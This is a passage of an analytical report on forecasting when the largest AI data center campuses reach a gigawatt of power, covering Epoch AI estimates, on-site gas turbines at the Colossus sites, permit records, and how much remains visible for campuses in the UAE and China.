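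xAI's projected build time of 12 months for Colossus 2 was the boldest of the five forecasts. If the build started in February 2025, as the projection implies, the campus took about 16 months to pass 1 GW, which is still faster than any of the four campuses in the previous section.

The main error at Fayetteville, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, was that the campus turned out smaller than expected. Two more buildings are going up, but they may not be for Microsoft, so the company's part of the site may never reach 1 GW. However, given Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the site's true IT power could be 1.4 times the estimate, in which case its facility power would already be just over 1 GW.

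A building can mislead a forecaster by looking finished before it has power, as happened at Meta's Prometheus campus. Meta put much of its equipment there in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly, and several groups of tents get their electricity from nearby gas plants. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had about 760,000 H100-equivalents as of late May, which made it the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Epoch AI later concluded from an August 31 infrared drone video that tents in the northern part of the site looked complete but were not yet connected to their power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* then gave the running capacity as 536,000 H100-equivalents and 471 MW.

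In one update in late November, Epoch AI raised its figure for Prometheus to 676 MW and its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW. A copy of its database from days earlier did not have Prometheus in the top five, where the lowest figure was 473 MW. Epoch AI makes such changes when it gets new evidence or reviews a site, which may be weeks after the equipment starts running. The delays in the table could therefore be wrong by a month or more.

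The projections and the results come from Epoch AI, so an error in how it measures a site could affect both. SemiAnalysis makes its own estimates and, according to Data Center Richness, ranked New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI had it reaching 1 GW before any other campus.

One of the November 2025 forecasts, from Epoch AI, was that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The campus now ranks first, with an estimated 1.475 million. This was a good forecast, a year ahead, for anyone who wanted to know the largest site in 2026 rather than the exact month it would pass 1 GW.

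### How fast the largest site is growing

Forecasters can also ignore individual plans and extend the growth of the largest campus. Epoch AI does this with every occasion since mid-2024 when a campus set a new record for IT power. There have been six, from Google's 237 MW site at Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to Colossus 2 at 946 MW in June 2026. A line fitted to the logarithms of those records gives growth of 2.3 times a year:

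future record = present record × 2.3^years

This growth rate is equivalent to doubling about every ten months, with a statistical range of eight to 13 months. But six records are a small sample, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own earlier record. When Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations that varied the dates and power figures within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 1.5 and 2.9 times a year.

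Computing capacity has grown faster. In June, Epoch AI estimated that it was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling about every seven months. Similar simulations gave factors of 2.3 to 5.1 a year.

The choice of trend matters more in longer forecasts. In 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. At that pace, computing capacity would multiply by about 6.3 in two years, compared with 10.8 if it doubled every seven months. The two studies didn't measure exactly the same systems, but a forecast that still used the older rate would be too low by a factor of 1.7 after two years.

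The next table compares the trend with campuses that developers are building. It lists the sites that, as of September, Epoch AI expected to break the record for IT power. The last column gives the values from extending a line fitted to the same six past records.

| Expected date | Campus | Projected IT power | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,270 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1,700 MW |
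| January 2028 | Hyperion | 1,676 MW | 3,420 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 4,060 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 4,620 MW |

So far, the record has stayed fairly close to the trend. Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in late November was about 10 percent below it. But the projects for 2028 would have only about half the power the trend predicts. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the future records and found growth of 1.5 times a year, or a doubling every 20 months.

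The lower figures for 2028 could mean that growth will slow, since power and construction workers are scarce, or that the list is incomplete. Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the sites that will hold the record through 2028, but it treats the apparent slowdown as weak evidence. At the slower growth rates in its simulations, all five future sites would be consistent with the past trend.

For computing over the same period, by contrast, Epoch AI expected in June that the record would stay flat until the second half of 2027 and then return to trend by early 2028. It expected a campus built by the developer QTS in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. To do that with about 1,700 MW, Hyperion would need chips that do almost twice as much work per watt as those now at Colossus 2. Such a forecast depends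 on chip deliveries as well as construction, but satellite images show only the construction.

In the June table, the record stayed at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026 until October 2027, but by late November Colossus 2 had raised that figure by about a third. An expansion at a known campus can appear in the data much later than a new site would, because the land, the substation and many of the buildings are already there.

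### Why site forecasts thin out after 2028

Most of the campuses that will set records in 2029 or 2030 may not exist yet, even as cleared land. Abilene took 29 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW, New Carlisle took 25, and Colossus 2 took about 16. If builders keep up that pace, a campus that reaches 1 GW in December 2029 could break ground between mid-2027 and the summer of 2028, too late to appear in satellite images from 2026.

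Epoch AI leaves out planned campuses until construction starts, so its list for any distant year will be too short. OpenAI's New Mexico campus had no projected start in the June data. By November, Epoch AI listed it as the third-largest planned site in the world, with 1,750 MW expected in 2028. The dataset contains dates as late as 2030, but Epoch AI considers it likely to cover the largest sites only through 2028.

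Plans also have more time to change. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater in Wisconsin would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete in September 2027. The first phase was about a month late. After Microsoft redesigned the later phases, the completion date slipped eight months, to May 2028.

The forecast of Fairwater's power was more accurate than the forecast of its design. Epoch AI had projected 3.3 GW of facility power from four buildings. The current plan has many more buildings, and its 2,263 MW of IT power would need 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, depending on the peak PUE. That is 4 to 18 percent less than projected.

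Local politics can stop a project at a late stage. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank is building a site for OpenAI, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed OpenAI's site in Michigan. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission put off a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions," GlobeSt reports. A forecaster can discount the planned total to allow for some of these failures, but can't easily predict which towns will reject a project.

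A forecast based on a growth trend doesn't need a list of sites, so it can extend past 2028, but the range of possible outcomes soon becomes very wide. Starting from 1,246 MW in November 2026, the largest campus would have about 15 GW of IT power in November 2029 if it grew 2.3 times a year, and about 4.2 GW if it grew 1.5 times a year. Both rates come from the same Epoch AI analysis, but their results differ by a factor of 3.6 after three years.

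Limits on power supply can help narrow that range. A campus with 15 GW of IT power would need 18 to 21 GW of facility power. Supplying it entirely from new gas plants would take more than half of the roughly 35 GW of turbines that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make in a year. One company could conceivably secure that much over several years, but it would have to outbid most other customers and would need to have placed its orders by now. The low end of the range looks much easier to supply.

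Even if the trend holds, it doesn't show which campus will house the computing power or who will own it. A government could use the trend to decide how much computing power to prepare for in 2029, then watch for land clearing and utility filings to learn where it will be. For 2027 and the first half of 2028, the sites already under construction are a better guide than the trend, with a few months added to each planned date.

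## How much does on-site gas power shorten the warning?

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, passed 1 GW of facility power about 15 months after the company bought a warehouse for it. It started on gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection, which can take four to seven years in a crowded region.

On-site gas shortens the lead time much more than the warning time, because outsiders seldom see a grid application anyway. If a developer builds new buildings, cleared land still gives about 16 months' warning of first power. If the developer refits an old factory, the warning can be as short as four months.

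### What developers buy instead of waiting

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a private power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At those figures, getting a 1 GW campus running five or six months early would bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of the plant.

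Thomas, who runs the data firm Cleanview, found only one project that plans to use heavy-duty turbines on site, since the makers have sold most of them years ahead. Other developers are buying smaller machines:

| Equipment | Size per unit | What makers or developers promise | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbines | 13–35 MW | GE Vernova: 14 days to install | Colossus 2: 18 on site within 14 weeks of the first email to the regulator |
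| Turbines derived from aircraft engines | 30–115 MW | Boom Supersonic: first deliveries in 2027 on a December 2025 order | Abilene: ten finished 13 months after the order |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | Monarch campus, West Virginia: deliveries 8 to 19 months after the order | New Albany, Ohio: 18 of the first 32 engines visible in May 2026 |
| Fuel cells | Many small units | Nebius: running within about seven months of the contract | Nothing yet at gigawatt scale |
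| Refurbished aircraft engines | About 50 MW | Sooner than new turbines | No dated example |

GE Vernova's 14 days covers only installing a turbine that has already arrived. The buyer also needs foundations, a gas supply, electrical equipment and usually pollution controls. On December 11, 2025, consultants for Colossus 2 told the state regulator that nine more turbines would arrive within a week but wouldn't run until their controls were ready. Some of that equipment was still incomplete on January 8, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the US civil rights organization's lawsuit over the site's air pollution.

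Piston engines work like very large truck engines. Each one produces relatively little power, so a big campus needs hundreds, but utilities compete for them less than for turbines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and they pollute little, which makes permits easier to get. The main supplier, Bloom Energy, was making about 1 GW a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by the end of the year. Even at the higher rate, one planned campus in New Mexico would take more than a year of Bloom's output.

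Some buyers find existing equipment. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s as 50 MW generators, and another developer bought six unused Siemens turbines ordered for a different project. Buyers can also buy someone else's place in a turbine maker's schedule. Holbrook and colleagues cite one sale at 16 percent above the fixed price, or 46 percent once all costs are included. Such a purchase can bring delivery within a couple of years instead of five, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every new buyer has to wait until 2030.

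### Colossus 1 started in an old factory

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, put its first Memphis campus in a closed Electrolux factory. Construction began in the spring of 2024, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, and the power company VoltaGrid started bringing in mobile gas generators that June. The first chips were running by early September, roughly four months after site work began by Thomas's estimate. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* puts the gap at 122 days. The NAACP says operations started in June, but it may be referring to the generators rather than the computers.

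A search for cleared land would have missed Colossus 1 because it was built in an existing factory. The generators were a better sign, but they arrived only three months before the chips started running. Their number became public only in April 2025, seven months after the site first had power, when the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images showing more than 30 turbines in use.

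The center gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue on the NAACP's behalf. The county approved 15 turbines in July, ten months after the first chips started running. xAI removed its unpermitted turbines only after the notice, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*.

Colossus 1 later moved to grid power. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a common plan, in which on-site generators supply a campus until the utility connects it and then become backup. They don't say when Colossus 1 switched.

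### Colossus 2 added turbines faster than outsiders could count them

In March 2025, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis for its second campus. By September the site had 200 MW running, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

The power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI subsidiary bought in July 2025. On July 25, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to install portable turbines. The department replied on July 29 that it understood the machines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers. Three turbines were on site by August 1.

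On August 18, xAI's consultants told the regulator by email that they expected 16 turbines. By September 10 they expected 18, with a combined capacity of 400.5 MW, so the regulator knew the plant's approximate size within seven weeks of xAI's first email. The NAACP attached the emails to its complaint the following April.

Aerial photographs confirmed 18 turbines on October 31. A thermal image from the same day showed at least nine of them running, which could supply 153 to 165 MW according to the ratings in the complaint. This is the earliest direct evidence of how much of the plant was in use. It makes the report of 200 MW in September plausible but does not confirm it.

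The plant had at least 27 turbines by January 3, 2026, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 354 MW of IT power. Counting the turbines would therefore have given almost the same estimate as counting the cooling units, which gave about 350 MW that month.

That calculation depends on each turbine's capacity. Thomas lists GE Vernova's trailer-mounted model at 35 MW, while the complaint gives 22 to 25 MW for those at Southaven. Using 35 MW for the 12 turbines of that model would have given a total of 420 MW instead of 288.

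The turbine count soon became much harder to follow. The plaintiffs' satellite image from April 7 showed at least 27 turbines. The regulator confirmed 46 in May, while Cleanview counted 59 in mid-May images. If the April count was complete, the number more than doubled in about five weeks. Court filings listed 57 in June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

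Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that by July the regulator had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1,775 MW of turbines would support almost 1,270 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the campus at only 946 MW in August. The extra turbines could have been spares, but by late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW. The turbines may therefore have indicated the campus's next size about four months early. The match could be partly luck, since the company had begun removing turbines by then.

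The next table shows how much warning each sign gives. For Colossus 2, "first power" means the 200 MW reported in September 2025, and "1 GW" means the facility power it reached in June 2026.

| Sign | Date | Months before first power | Months before 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: work starts at the factory | May 2024 | 4 | Not reached |
| Colossus 1: generators arrive | June 2024 | 3 | Not reached |
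| Colossus 1: thermal images of over 30 turbines | April 2025 | Too late | Not reached |
| Colossus 2: warehouse purchase | March 2025 | 6 | 15 |
| Colossus 2: power site purchase | July 2025 | 2 | 11 |
| Colossus 2: first turbines on site | August 2025 | 1 | 10 |
| Colossus 2: aerial photographs of 18 turbines | October 2025 | Too late | 8 |
| Colossus 2: permit for 41 permanent turbines | March 2026 | Too late | 3 |

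The March 2025 purchase gave the longest warning but the least information, because a warehouse of that size could hold anything from a few megawatts of equipment to several hundred. The October photographs came too late to warn of first power, but they made it possible to estimate the plant's size usefully eight months before the campus reached 1 GW.

### Temporary units and fast approvals hide projects

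Mississippi treated the Southaven turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. When the fleet reached 46, the regulator told the news site Mississippi Today that xAI didn't have to report further additions, according to News From The States. Outsiders therefore had neither a permit application nor an official running count, and had to rely on photographs, satellite images and records requests.

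Ohio has made approval faster for permanent plants too. House Bill 15, signed in 2025, created a 45-day process for on-site power plants with no public notice, hearing or required consultation with local officials, according to Thomas. A new campus building takes much longer than 45 days to build, so a developer could apply well into construction and still get approval in time, in which case the filing would give less warning than the cleared land.

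Texas can issue permits even faster. One developer applied for a standard permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant on December 19, 2025, paid a $900 fee, and received authorization on January 14.

A Mississippi lawsuit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines could restore some of the lost warning. The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026, and in June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds, because the military uses SpaceXAI's Grok models. The judge refused on October 19, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's claim that turbines on trailers are mobile sources exempt from permits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

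Those rulings let the case continue without deciding it. At the end of October, the court still hadn't ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines. In *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects an appeal on the main legal questions.

If the ruling on trailers stands, it could lengthen the warning considerably. A gas plant normally needs a full federal review if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and the NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides. Regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application, including at least 30 days for public comment. An application for a plant like this could therefore appear up to a year before the turbines start, whereas xAI had turbines on site a week after its first email.

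Developers could avoid some of this by using piston engines. Holbrook and colleagues note that portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months are still exempt from the usual permit rules, but turbines of this size are not.

The Southaven plant is becoming easier to track. An agreement with the state requires SpaceXAI to replace the 69 temporary turbines with its permitted 1.2 GW plant by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. Hardiman (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* that the company had removed the first 11 by the end of August.

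### Gas plants also leave new evidence

Unlike a campus that draws only from the grid, one that makes its own power has a generating plant that observers can watch, with rows of machines, a gas supply and, in most cases, an air permit.

The machines at Southaven are each 100 feet long and weigh more than 200,000 pounds, according to the plaintiffs' description in a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Each is about three pixels long in a free Sentinel-2 image, which is enough to show a long row as a change on the ground but not to identify the machines. A detailed commercial image can identify them. Black fabric on the fence hides much of the Southaven plant from the road, but not from above.

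Many sites also need batteries, because power demand from AI training can change faster than a gas generator can respond. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI installed large Tesla battery units to smooth it. Thomas spotted what appeared to be storage containers beside Meta's gas plants in Ohio, but he had found no permits showing them.

Air permits often list the model and number of generators, but a developer may request far more than it will build. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas applied for 5,230 MW of generation, while its known gas contract would supply gas for only about 750 MW. The developer may sign more contracts later, but for now the contract is the safer basis for estimating the size of the first stage.

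A gas pipeline filing can give earlier warning. In July 2026, a pipeline company filed with federal regulators to build a 13-mile line to the utility plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus. Service is due in February 2028, so the filing gave 19 months' notice of the gas supply. Texas developers can build their own lines within the state and mainly need approval from its Railroad Commission, so an observer there would have to check state records instead.

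Local opposition also produces evidence. Residents near Southaven complained about noise, environmental groups hired aircraft to photograph the turbines, and the lawsuit put the consultants' emails on the public record. None of this happens on a predictable schedule, and a quiet plant in a remote area may attract no attention.

### Why the counts of on-site power differ

In Cleanview's mid-2026 dataset, Thomas lists 59 US data-center projects with about 90 GW of planned on-site generation. Only four of them had any of it operating:

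| Status | Projects | Generating capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

About three-quarters of the operating capacity was at the two Colossus campuses, and most of the rest was at Abilene. The fourth site was a 132 MW plant in Virginia, where the developer Vantage has run a data center on eight turbines since September 2025 because the utility couldn't connect it for years.

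The research firm BloombergNEF counted about 114 GW of planned capacity in March 2026, across 115 projects worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90 percent of the projects were in the US. BloombergNEF's total is higher than the other firm's partly because it covers other countries and nearly twice as many projects. Both firms rely on permits and company announcements, so their totals include plans that may never go ahead. However, both firms found that about 2 GW was operating.

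BloombergNEF and Cleanview appear to disagree more about construction. BloombergNEF had about 7.5 GW under way, compared with 1.1 GW in Cleanview's table, probably because a campus can be under construction before anyone starts on its power plant. Thomas gets about 7.8 GW when he counts the planned generation at every campus where building has begun, even if the generators haven't arrived.

The boldest claim comes from SemiAnalysis, where Holbrook and colleagues report 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI computing on site, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. But 75 GW is more than twice the 35.6 GW that Cleanview lists as permitted, under construction or operating.

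If both figures are right, developers have bought equipment for many projects that haven't yet appeared in public permits, which would make permits less useful as an early warning. Part of the gap could also come from spare machines, projects outside the US or sites that Cleanview hasn't found.

Some of the orders may not lead to a campus either, since Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who have paid deposits on turbines without a site for them. Holbrook's team says it tracks orders project by project, but it sells the underlying data and publishes too little of it for an outsider to check the total.

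Even real orders will take years to fill. INNIO, one of the largest makers of gas engines, could produce 3.5 GW in 2025 and plans to reach about 10 GW a year by 2030. Cleanview expects total on-site capacity in the US to reach 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The 13 GW figure assumes that every project with a signed tenant finishes on time.

A project without a tenant can stop altogether. Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The company plans up to 17 GW there and has already bought several turbines, but it can't raise the money to finish without a tenant.

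### Gas was slow at Project Jupiter and Vineland

Project Jupiter is a campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. In November 2025, its developers applied for air permits for two gas plants. One would have had 54 turbines and a capacity of about 1,677 MW. The other would have been larger, for a total of more than 3.3 GW.

The developers tried to keep each plant just below the 250-ton threshold that triggers a full federal review. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full output, so they proposed limiting its operation to keep emissions at or below 248.9 tons. State regulators objected that they couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold, and the developers lowered it to 245 tons. The public then submitted about 7,155 comments, and the state agreed to hold a hearing.

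On April 27, 2026, the developers withdrew both applications and announced they would use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells instead. The switch would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent, but New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the new permit process in August and refused in September to let it resume.

The gas supply was late too. The pipeline company had a contract to begin service on August 15, 2026, but it had no approved route by then and later moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues consider April or May more likely, with enough gas for the whole plant in mid-2028. Someone who found the first permit applications in November 2025 would have had at least 17 months' warning of first gas, but would have been wrong about the equipment and overestimated the capacity by more than a third.

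In September 2025, the cloud company Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with 300 MW of computing at Vineland, New Jersey, for $17.4 billion over five years. Nebius was to deliver it in nine stages, seven of which depended on a 400 MW gas plant starting in 2026. By mid-2026 the plant still had no air permit. Nebius replaced the planned engines with 328 MW of fuel cells, partly because fuel cells were easier to permit.

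In both cases, a forecaster who assumed that on-site gas could start within a few months would have predicted too early a date. But the permit disputes were public, so anyone following them could have corrected the forecast before the planned dates.

### The warning that remains

Once a campus no longer has to wait for the grid, its start date depends on the slowest of the remaining steps. If they all begin together:

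time to first power = longest of (building, generators, permits, gas supply)

Abilene and New Carlisle both suggest that the building on a new campus takes about 16 months to construct. The ten turbines at Abilene took 13 months from order to completion. A permit can take less than a month in Texas and up to a year elsewhere. If there is already enough gas nearby, the building is the slowest step, and the developer could clear the land and wait three months to order turbines without delaying the campus. The turbine order would then come after the first satellite evidence.

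If the site needs a long new pipeline, gas can become the slowest step. The Louisiana line is planned to take 19 months, three months longer than the building, and the delay at Project Jupiter could be much greater.

The table compares these cases with Hyperion, where a utility had to explain its new plants to state regulators.

| How the campus gets built and powered | First dependable sign | Months before first power | Months before 1 GW |
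|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings, utility plants (Hyperion) | Utility application | 38 (projected) | 38 (projected) |
| New buildings, no wait for power | Land clearing | 16 | 25–29 |
| Refitted warehouse, on-site gas (Colossus 2) | Warehouse purchase | 6 | 15 |
| Refitted factory, on-site gas (Colossus 1) | Start of work | 4 | Not reached |

A new campus with on-site gas gives up to 22 months less warning of first power than Hyperion does. The difference would be about 11 months if Meta starts Hyperion in early 2027, as its finished roofs suggest it could. Switching to on-site gas doesn't shorten the warning compared with a campus that nobody noticed until crews cleared the land.

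Refitting an old building shortens the warning by another 10 to 12 months. This is the hardest case for satellite monitoring, because the free images show no newly cleared land. An observer who bought detailed images of such a site every three months could lose up to three of the four months' warning before getting a useful one.

Colossus 2 still took nine months to grow from a reported 200 MW to 1 GW of facility power. A government that worried mainly about gigawatt-scale training and kept counting turbines would have had time to notice the expansion after the first chips started running.

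## How much can be seen when a campus is built abroad?

Outsiders learned about SpaceXAI's turbines from emails to a state regulator, a lawsuit and photographs taken from aircraft. In China or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), they would have had little beyond overhead images. Satellites can photograph a building site in Inner Mongolia as easily as one in Tennessee, but the documents that explain it may be missing.

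| | Countries with public planning records | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence that disappears** | Utility cases like Entergy's, in many countries | Permits, utility applications, some addresses | Most permits and utility applications, often the view of the substation |
| **Evidence that remains** | Planning applications, generator permits, images | Images, announcements, power-plant financing | Images, local notices, official plans, press reports |
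| **Power supply** | Years if the site needs new lines, much less with a spare connection | State bodies plan plants and demand together | Fast, with chips usually scarcer than power |

### Countries with public planning records

In the UK, every local planning authority must keep a public register of planning applications. The European Union requires an environmental permit for sites that can burn 50 MW or more of fuel, and the public can comment on the application. The UK has a similar rule. A diesel generator turns about 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to around 20 MW of backup power. Any campus of several hundred megawatts with ordinary backup would exceed it, and an observer could find much the same documents as at Abilene.

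A campus built abroad will probably lack a filing like the one that revealed Hyperion's size. In much of Europe, as in Texas, private companies can build power plants without justifying them to a utility regulator. Access to permits also varies locally, and Epoch AI finds that some places put none online.

Power abroad often takes as long to arrive as in the US if the site needs a new transmission line, but places with surplus electricity are quicker. Northern Norway, for example, has plenty of hydropower and little local demand. When OpenAI announced a 230 MW campus near Narvik in July 2025, it aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, 17 months later. That schedule was only a target, but it's about as short as the time from land clearing to first power at Abilene.

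### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster near Abu Dhabi that the state-backed company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. It's the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus.

| Date | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | The two governments announce the 5 GW campus and its 1 GW first phase |
| May 22, 2025 | The companies promise the first 200 MW in 2026 |
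| June 9, 2025 | Crews begin clearing land for two buildings |
| November 16, 2025 | Both buildings are partly built, with no clear sign of others |
| December 5, 2025 | The first stage is expected in the third quarter of 2026 |
| September 11, 2026 | Reuters reports that the UAE is revising the 5 GW plan |
| November 23, 2026 | Epoch AI still lists 0 MW running |
| December 1, 2026 | 200 MW of IT power (projected) |
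| January 2028 | 1,000 MW of IT power (projected) |

The first sign of the UAE campus was a public ceremony. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gave the project's size 25 days before the first land clearing recorded in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. A week after the ceremony, the companies named the Nvidia systems they would install, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. If the first 200 MW starts when Epoch AI projects, the announcement will have given more than 18 months' warning. At New Carlisle, by contrast, crews were clearing land before Amazon announced anything.

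This early warning depended on two governments wanting publicity, since no law required them to publish the plan. Much less evidence was available once construction started. Epoch AI's only detailed image of the site is more than a year old. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, an entry in a commercial directory, gives no power figure, and the directory no longer shows the public exact locations in parts of the Middle East because of the conflict there.

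Epoch AI bases its December 2026 date for the Abu Dhabi site largely on a comparison with Khazna's delayed data center in Ajman, which is now due that month. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both sites to be ready at the same time. The estimate is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence for it.

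Other reports don't establish how far construction has progressed. Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first stage. In October 2026, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that stage as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company who said work had never stopped. An opinion article in The National that month, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), called the progress unclear.

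The 2028 projection is shakier because it assumes that construction of eight more 100 MW buildings would begin in stages over several months from December 2025, and that each would take about a year and a half. Epoch AI saw none of them in its last detailed image. An analyst could test that assumption with free Sentinel-2 images.

The wider plan has also changed since the projection's starting point. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a month later an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. Six unnamed people told Reuters the UAE was rethinking how and where to build, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, adds that Reuters couldn't establish whether officials had approved the new plan or how it would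 affect the schedule.

### How quickly the UAE can supply power

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to The National. That is an average of nearly 20 GW, so 200 MW of new demand adds about 1 percent, which existing plants may well be able to supply. The full 5 GW would add about 25 percent, more than any grid is likely to have spare.

Two new projects would help power the campus. One is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, built specifically to supply data centers. The other combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. Together they would cover the first phase's 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power, but less than half of what the full campus would need.

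The National presents coordination as the country's main advantage, since state-backed companies plan the power plants, the lines and much of the demand together. This also removes evidence, because a developer that doesn't have to apply to a separate utility leaves no application in a queue. The financing of a large power plant is still public, however, and observers could tell from the Al Dhafra plant that data centers were coming, even if they couldn't identify every site.

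Chip supply could delay the later stages more than electricity supply. Epoch AI says reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a year's supply would equal about 250,000 H100s, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW. The UAE's access to advanced US chips without individual licenses also expires around April 2027. The US government may therefore learn more from export paperwork than outsiders can from the construction site.

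### China has more power than chips

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its energy regulator, compared with about 49 GW in the US. Much of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce well below their rated capacity on average, but the difference is still very large. China also builds transmission quickly. In January 2016, its main grid company started work on a line of about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang to Anhui, and it brought the line into service in 2019. The much shorter SunZia line in the US took 17 years to reach construction.

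Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has cited fast construction and strong energy infrastructure as Chinese advantages, according to TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so he has an interest in the debate, but the research firm Rhodium Group also ranks China ahead in energy. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors.

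The shortage of chips is severe. Huawei, China's main supplier of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A large part of the problem is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its domestic supply, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

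The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans a roughly 1 GW site at Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the report. If the site had as much computing power per megawatt as Huawei's current campus in the same region, filling it would take the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. That is nearly the combined computing power of all the Ascend 910Cs, one of Huawei's two main AI chips, that China had acquired by the time of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. An observer who saw a gigawatt of power equipment at Ulanqab therefore couldn't safely assume that enough chips to use it would follow.

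### What remains visible in China

For Chinese sites, Epoch AI lacks many of the permits and company disclosures it uses in the US. Even the substation is often indoors, with only its cables visible.

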